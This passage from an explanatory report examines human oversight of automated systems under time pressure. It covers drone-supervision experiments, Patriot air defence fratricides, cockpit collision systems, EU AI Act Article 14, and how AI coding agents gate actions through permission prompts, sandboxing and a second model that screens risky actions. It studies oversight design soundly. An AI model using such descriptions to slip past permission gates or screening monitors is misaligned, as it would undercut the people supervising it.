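A designer can also make a hurried choice easier by removing options instead of adding a way out. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Give Me a Choice* with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten 40-second flights, and a problem such as strong wind, a failing propeller or a tree in the way arose in the last ten seconds of each. Six actions then appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately, and people had up to 7 seconds to choose one. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it advised against, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out.

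People with one selectable action were the most accurate and the fastest, and found the task less demanding than people with four or six. Their accuracy was almost guaranteed, since the only button they could press was always the right one. More surprisingly, the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed over the whole session.

Part of the reason may be how the researchers chose which actions to keep. For the groups with two and four actions, they kept the wrong actions that people in an earlier study had picked most often, so greying out the less popular ones removed few of the likely mistakes. The paper's estimates imply that about half of the people with two actions chose correctly on the first flight, the same as if they had clicked at random, compared with about a third of those with six. This gap had almost disappeared by the ninth flight.

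People with only one option felt less in control, rating their autonomy on a seven-point scale up to half a point lower than the other groups after the first flight and 0.7 to 1 point lower after the fifth. They also came to see the task as less meaningful, although their motivation didn't differ. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous chose more accurately. Faas and colleagues read this as a possible benefit of autonomy, but accurate choices could equally have made people feel more autonomous, since participants learned after each flight whether they had saved the drone.

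People who lose control over their work may try to get it back. Faas and colleagues describe a case study of loan officers who entered applicants' details into an AI system and passed on its decision. Some began to alter the details to get the outcome they wanted. An operator who can't reject a plan could do something similar, such as reporting a fault on a working vehicle. This would also corrupt the records that others use to judge the aid.

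### Who feels responsible

The researchers made every action on the tenth flight lead to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one failure, and then asked who was to blame. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with one available action felt less morally responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood the situation less well. The groups with two, four and six actions felt equally responsible.

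People shared out the blame but did not simply move it to the machine. The number of actions made no significant difference to how responsible they held the AI's developer. The paper is inconsistent about the AI itself. Its abstract reports no difference, but its results include a significant one between the groups with one and six actions.

People could also refuse every action, which was the closest thing in this experiment to a way out, but they seldom did. The counts for the four groups add up to 50 refusals in about 2,800 decisions, though the discussion gives 44. The group with one action accounted for 22 of the 50. But refusing could never save the drone, so we can't infer from the low figure how often operators would use a deferral that led to a supervisor or a safe landing.

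Having two buttons was enough to keep people feeling responsible, which worries the researchers. A designer could add a second button that makes no practical difference, and operators might feel in charge without having any more influence. They would then accept blame for a decision the interface had already made, which is a different problem from delegating to avoid blame. Asking operators whether they feel responsible is therefore a poor way to find out whether they have control. Checking how often their choice changes the outcome would be more useful.

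### Why a perfect AI proves little

The accuracy results depend on an AI that never greys out the right action, and few real aids are that good. When only one button works, the operator and the AI together are only as accurate as the AI alone, and the operator adds a few seconds of delay. If the AI is wrong, the operator can only refuse, which helps only when it is safe to do nothing.

When an AI is imperfect, showing operators its top two options instead of only its first lets them correct some of its mistakes, but also lets them reject choices that were right. Suppose the AI's first choice is right on 85 flights in 100 and its second on another 10, and people pick the right button three times out of four when it is one of the two. They correct 7 or 8 of the 15 flights that the first choice would have got wrong, but they choose wrongly on about 21 flights where it was right. People therefore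 get about 71 flights right with two buttons, compared with 85 with only the first choice.

By accuracy alone, the single button does best again, but only because these operators are worse than the AI at choosing between its top two suggestions. If they chose correctly nine times out of ten, they would save 85 or 86 flights, matching the single button. The experiment with a perfect AI doesn't show which kind of operator is more realistic, because people had no AI mistakes to catch until the last flight, where nothing would have worked. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of restricting people's choices will be less clear when the AI doesn't always offer the right solution.

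The participants were also novices who faced ten emergencies in a row. Real drone supervisors would have much more time between emergencies, and an expert pilot might resent losing options that a novice would never use.

### The experiment that would settle it

Shaw and Nave, Swaroop and colleagues, and Gor and colleagues each tested part of what a designer would want to know, but none varied the deadline while letting people choose between delegating and asking for more information.

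*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) proposes a study that would come close to answering this question. The proposal grew out of an experiment with 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them in computing. The students watched a video of everyday actions, inspected an AI's answer to a question about it, and said what they would do with a similar video in future. They chose to use the AI but check its work 59% of the time, to reject its help 29% of the time, and to delegate fully 12% of the time. Even when they reported high trust in the AI, they kept control in 79% of cases.

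The students became more willing to delegate as the session went on. With each additional video, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22%, so by the seventh they were more than three times as high as at the first. Trust did not show a similar trend. This looks like the start of a habit, but Chiatti and colleagues point out that tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could also explain it. The students only stated what they intended to do, their answers had no consequences, and the paper mentions no deadline.

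In the proposed study, people would watch short recorded lessons and answer questions. They could hand parts of the work to an AI, asking it to find the relevant moment in the video, draft an answer or write an explanation. They could then check the evidence, change the draft or take the task back, and would remain responsible for the final answer. The researchers would vary time pressure by setting more questions than people could comfortably finish in the time available. They would also plant errors in some of the AI's answers, and could deduct points when people gave no supporting evidence.

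For each task, the software would log how much the person delegated, how they checked it, and whether and how they took back control. Chiatti and colleagues want to analyse these together because a count of delegations alone would not show that someone who delegates a lot but steps in quickly may be supervising better than someone who delegates a little and never checks.

The design has not been tested, and it would solve only part of the problem. A student with a set of questions and a fixed session loses almost nothing by skipping a hard question and coming back to it, but an operator with 12 seconds for each mission can't do that. To isolate what each option adds, researchers would also need to compare screens with neither option, with delegation only, with information requests only, and with both, each under a short and a long deadline, which makes eight conditions. If each person handled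 80 missions with an aid that is wrong one time in five, they would see only two of its mistakes in each condition, the same problem that limited Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment.

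## Which of these options do air defence systems, cockpits and AI agents offer?

Designers of working equipment have had to choose which replies to offer without an experiment comparing the options, and their choices differ widely. The table describes five arrangements by what the person can reply, how long they have, and what happens if they do nothing.

| System | Possible replies | Time | If nobody replies |
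|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot air defence, semi-automatic mode | Order the launch or hold fire | Seconds to about a minute | No launch |
| Patriot air defence, automatic mode | Stop the launch | Seconds to about a minute | The system fires |
| Airliner collision avoidance | Fly the instructed climb or descent, or don't | About 5 seconds to begin | Most aircraft carry on as before |
| F-16 ground-collision recovery | Override it | A second or two | The aircraft pulls up |
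| AI coding agent's permission prompt | Allow once, always allow, refuse | No limit | The agent waits |

### Patriot and the Tornado

Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two operating modes. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with it in the late 1970s, explains them in a 2017 essay for the think tank CNAS. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to order the launch (management by consent). In automatic mode, the system launches unless somebody stops it (management by exception).

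On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew checked whether the track was friendly, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

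The summary omits Patriot's operating mode but shows which options the crew had. They could ask for information by sending an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado didn't answer because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that its cockpit displays did not show. The battery could not try a simpler, unencrypted code that all the coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The crew therefore got no reply, which was consistent with both an enemy missile and a friendly aircraft with broken equipment.

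The crew could also have deferred. The inquiry concluded that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a real anti-radiation missile would have hit them while they waited. Consulting someone else was difficult because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

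The crew had about a minute to decide, five times as long as the operator of our vehicle screen has. Their training probably rushed them more than the time limit did. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

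The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached similar conclusions about Patriot's record in the war. It described the operating protocol as largely automatic and the operators as trained to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles over 30 days while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

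With so many friendly flights, even a tiny error rate is dangerous. If Patriot mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for an incoming missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly one alarm in three would be false. A crew would therefore be wrong to trust an alarm just because the system was right about 99.99% of friendly flights.

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, the Army kept launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. This was meant to give operators more control, but a Patriot then shot down a second coalition aircraft in the war. The tactical director had ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, recounts this from Hawley's history of Patriot, according to which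 the director either didn't know this would happen or forgot in the heat of the moment. Operators can't use an option properly if its effect depends on a setting they have lost track of.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. But more control can also make a response too slow. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) illustrates this with a fictional attack on an American destroyer. The ship's Aegis system can fire defensive missiles by itself, but it is set to require permission, as is usual in peacetime. When the crew hear the alarm, they have less than five seconds, and they give permission too late.

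Some of the most useful control over a weapon happens before an alarm. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes interfaces that let operators monitor a weapon, adjust its settings, override it or deactivate it. People also control a weapon by limiting its targets and the area where it operates. Tighter criteria for identifying Iraqi missiles might have kept the Tornado off the crew's list of threats, and somebody could have set them without time pressure. Puscas adds that an interface gives control only if it is usable and the operator has enough training. Both conditions get harder to meet as weapons become more autonomous.

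### A minimum of five seconds

The law could require systems to give operators more time to judge a recommendation. In 2026, ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposed a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Current US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum time.

The proposal has two kinds of exception. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Some defensive systems would be exempt altogether, including guns that shoot down artillery shells and vehicle protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds. These systems target projectiles, and must respond before the projectile arrives.

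ARI bases the number on two kinds of research. Studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars suggest that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds and then levels off. The upper limit comes from research on telling friend from foe in combat, in which position updates delayed by roughly ten seconds made identification significantly worse.

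The second finding doesn't support a limit on thinking time. It shows that old information is harmful, but an operator who studies a constantly updating screen for ten seconds still has current information. The driving studies are more relevant, but a driver takes in a familiar kind of scene, while an operator checking a target may have to work out whether two sensors have detected the same ship. Five seconds could be enough to see the recommendation but far too little to find a mistake in it.

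ARI itself raises several objections to the delay. A country that imposed it could lose ground to China or Russia if their weapons fired at machine speed. Time alone also isn't enough for operators to exercise judgment, because they need training, a clear display and commanders who expect them to question the machine. ARI answers the first objection with the exemptions and by pointing out that slow networks and computers already delay weapon systems. Because of the second, it treats five seconds as a minimum that commanders can raise, for example where there are many civilians.

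Patriot had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile and the second aircraft as a ballistic missile, so an exemption for intercepting incoming weapons would apparently have covered both shots. The proposal doesn't address this problem. Its rule depends on the machine having identified the target correctly, which is what the operator is supposed to check.

ARI also puts the time from detection to impact in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, while the official inquiry gives the crew about one minute to decide whether to fire. If the inquiry is right, the crew had many times the proposed five-second minimum and still made the mistake. Even on ARI's figure, the rule might have added little or nothing, and ARI acknowledges that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have prevented the mistake.

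Even with a minimum review time for each recommendation, an operator can have less time than that to think about each one. If ten recommendations arrive together and their five-second windows run at the same time, the operator has an average of half a second for each. To prevent this, a rule would need to limit how many decisions can wait for one person at once, or start each window only when the previous one closes.

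That matters most when people have created the time pressure themselves. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes an inherent shortage of time from an induced one. Nuclear early warning has an inherent shortage, since a missile typically lands within 30 minutes of launch. AI might detect a launch sooner, but leaders could use up the time gained checking that the detection was real.

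An induced shortage of time arises when commanders expect people to keep up with the machine. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports about Israel's use of AI to recommend bombing targets in Gaza, in which an anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each target. These reports are disputed. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think early accounts of operators having only seconds were probably wrong, and attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Either way, commanders could have allowed more time, because they were not responding to an incoming missile.

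### Cadets with seven or ten seconds

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues also tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, responded to advice under a short time limit. The cadets judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five unhurried practice rounds, each cadet did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

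In most rounds, cadets gave an answer, saw advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger, who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

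| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% of rounds | 9.0% of rounds |
| Did not follow the AI's right answer | 44.4% of rounds | 45.1% of rounds |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than similar members of the public, but no less reluctant to take good advice. The first finding is stronger. The percentages seem to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of them. If so, cadets gave in to about 8% of the wrong advice and the public to about 18%. These figures are close to the researchers' estimates of 8.3% and 18.2%, which adjust for age, practice scores and other differences.

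The reluctance figure is harder to interpret. If about half of the advice was right, then 44% of all rounds is nearly nine in ten of the rounds with right advice, and few people reject good advice that often. The figure is probably this high because the researchers counted someone as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who answered "enemy" and then saw the AI give the same answer would count as having rejected the advice.

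The public also had a better reason to follow the AI. They were right 52% of the time on a question with two answers, which is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The groups still differed after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The three years between the surveys could also explain the difference, since the cadets were surveyed after ChatGPT came out and had considerably more experience of AI.

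Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. It hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The public responded about the same to every adviser. A label about testing takes a second to read, so trained operators may be able to use it even under time pressure.

The survey can't show how the time limit affected participants, because every group had one in the main rounds. Participants also couldn't delegate, ask for more information or wait, so the survey doesn't show whether those options would have helped. It does support training for people who must confirm or revise advice quickly, and the laboratory experiments on approval under deadlines might support this too.

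Operators can also reject good information. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead.

### Two cockpit systems

Cockpits contain some of the clearest examples of designers deliberately removing replies. An airliner's traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. It first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it instructs them to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point.

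The pilots should begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds. They have no button for asking why, but the early alert takes the place of an information request by showing them where to look before they have to act. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

Checking the instruction first would be a mistake because it leaves the aircraft less time to climb. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute gains 25 feet a second. If the instruction comes 25 seconds before the closest point and the pilot starts climbing after 5 seconds, the aircraft gains about 500 feet. If the pilot spends 12 seconds checking before starting to climb, it gains only about 325 feet.

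Both crews also have to follow the same source of instructions. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told a Russian airliner to descend just before its TCAS instructed it to climb. The crew followed the controller. The crew of a cargo jet on a crossing path followed their TCAS instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard. Under international procedures, pilots are now supposed to follow the TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

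This is a forced choice with a strongly preferred answer. On most airliners, the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre, so an instruction has no effect unless the pilot follows it. Some Airbus aircraft let the autopilot fly it, which moves the system from management by consent much closer to management by exception.

The automatic ground-collision system that the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014 acts without the pilot's approval, though the pilot can override it. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When it is almost too late to avoid a crash, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard, then returns control to the pilot.

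A fighter jet's automatic ground-collision recovery acts without asking for approval, because the pilot may have passed out in a tight turn or lost track of which way is up. It waits until a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have pulled up, so it seldom interferes with deliberate low flying.

An unnecessary pull-up by the F-16's system is uncomfortable and may spoil a manoeuvre, while failing to pull up when necessary destroys the aircraft. The system also works from a map of fixed terrain, whereas a TCAS instruction depends on what the pilots of another aircraft do. An unnecessary TCAS instruction can send an airliner towards other traffic. Patriot in automatic mode, like the F-16's system, acts without an answer from its operator, but its mistakes are irreversible, so the F-16 is a poor argument for letting weapons act without one.

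### Permission prompts

AI agents that write code, run commands or operate a web browser for a user usually ask before doing something that could cause harm. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, normally asks before editing a file or running a command that could change something. According to its documentation, the user can allow the action once, allow that kind of action from now on, or refuse and explain what to do instead.

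When an AI agent requests permission to run a project's tests, the user can allow the command once. "Always allow" delegates the decision for every later run of the same command, much like the standing policies in Miller's designs for supervising vehicles. A user who refuses with an explanation can also correct the plan without taking over the work, which a reject button alone doesn't allow.

Claude Code also has modes that change how often it asks for permission. One accepts file edits automatically but still asks about most other commands. Another lets the agent read and propose a plan without changing anything. A third skips nearly all the prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only in an isolated environment. In 2026, the company added an automatic mode in which a second AI model screens actions and blocks those it considers risky. If it blocks several, the agent goes back to asking the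 user.

Agents that use a web browser have slightly different controls. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025 and later absorbed into ChatGPT, asked the user for confirmation before significant steps such as placing an order, and handed back the browser for passwords and payment details. On sensitive sites, such as email, it paused if the user stopped paying attention. Pausing is a cautious timeout default, and web tasks can usually tolerate the delay.

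An AI agent's prompt waits until the user answers it, so the pressure comes from the number of prompts rather than a deadline. If an agent sends 40 prompts in an hour and the user needs 15 seconds to switch back, read and answer each one, the prompts take 10 minutes. Someone running three such agents would spend half the hour on prompts, and each agent would sit idle while it waited for an answer.

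When introducing the automatic mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, so most prompts interrupt people without changing what happens. Like the agreement figures for the vehicle aid, this rate doesn't show over-reliance by itself, because it leaves out how many bad requests people refuse.

Experienced users of Claude Code delegate more to the agent but also interrupt it more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it for about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent after a message from the user.

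Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This move from management by consent to management by exception could be sensible if users have learned where the agent goes wrong. However, people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the rest to begin with, and neither rate measures how many mistakes users missed.

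The agent can also ask the user for information that only the user has, such as which of two designs they prefer. On the most complex tasks, according to the same report, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. A good question can take less attention than a dozen permission prompts, because the answer shapes all the work that follows. But asking helps only if the agent recognises what it doesn't know, and if the user has walked away, the work stops until they return.

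Sandboxing also reduces the number of prompts. It confines an agent to certain files and network connections chosen in advance, so the agent can act freely within those limits and needs permission only to go beyond them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. Users then have more time for each remaining prompt, and those prompts are likelier to be about something that matters. As with Patriot's criteria, setting the limits beforehand replaces many hurried decisions.

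### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly
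- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar

The last two abilities, rejecting and stopping, correspond to buttons. The article doesn't require a button for delegating the choice, requesting more information, or passing the case to a colleague, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, it generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

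The first three abilities depend heavily on time, though the article doesn't mention it. An overseer with a reject button and 12 seconds to decide may not have time to interpret the output, so the provider would have to test whether they do. The same applies to an overseer who has no deadline for each case but must finish 300 by the end of the day.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 covers few of the systems described here. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover Patriot, and aircraft equipment comes mainly under separate aviation rules. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it writes code, although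 an agent that ranks job applicants could be.
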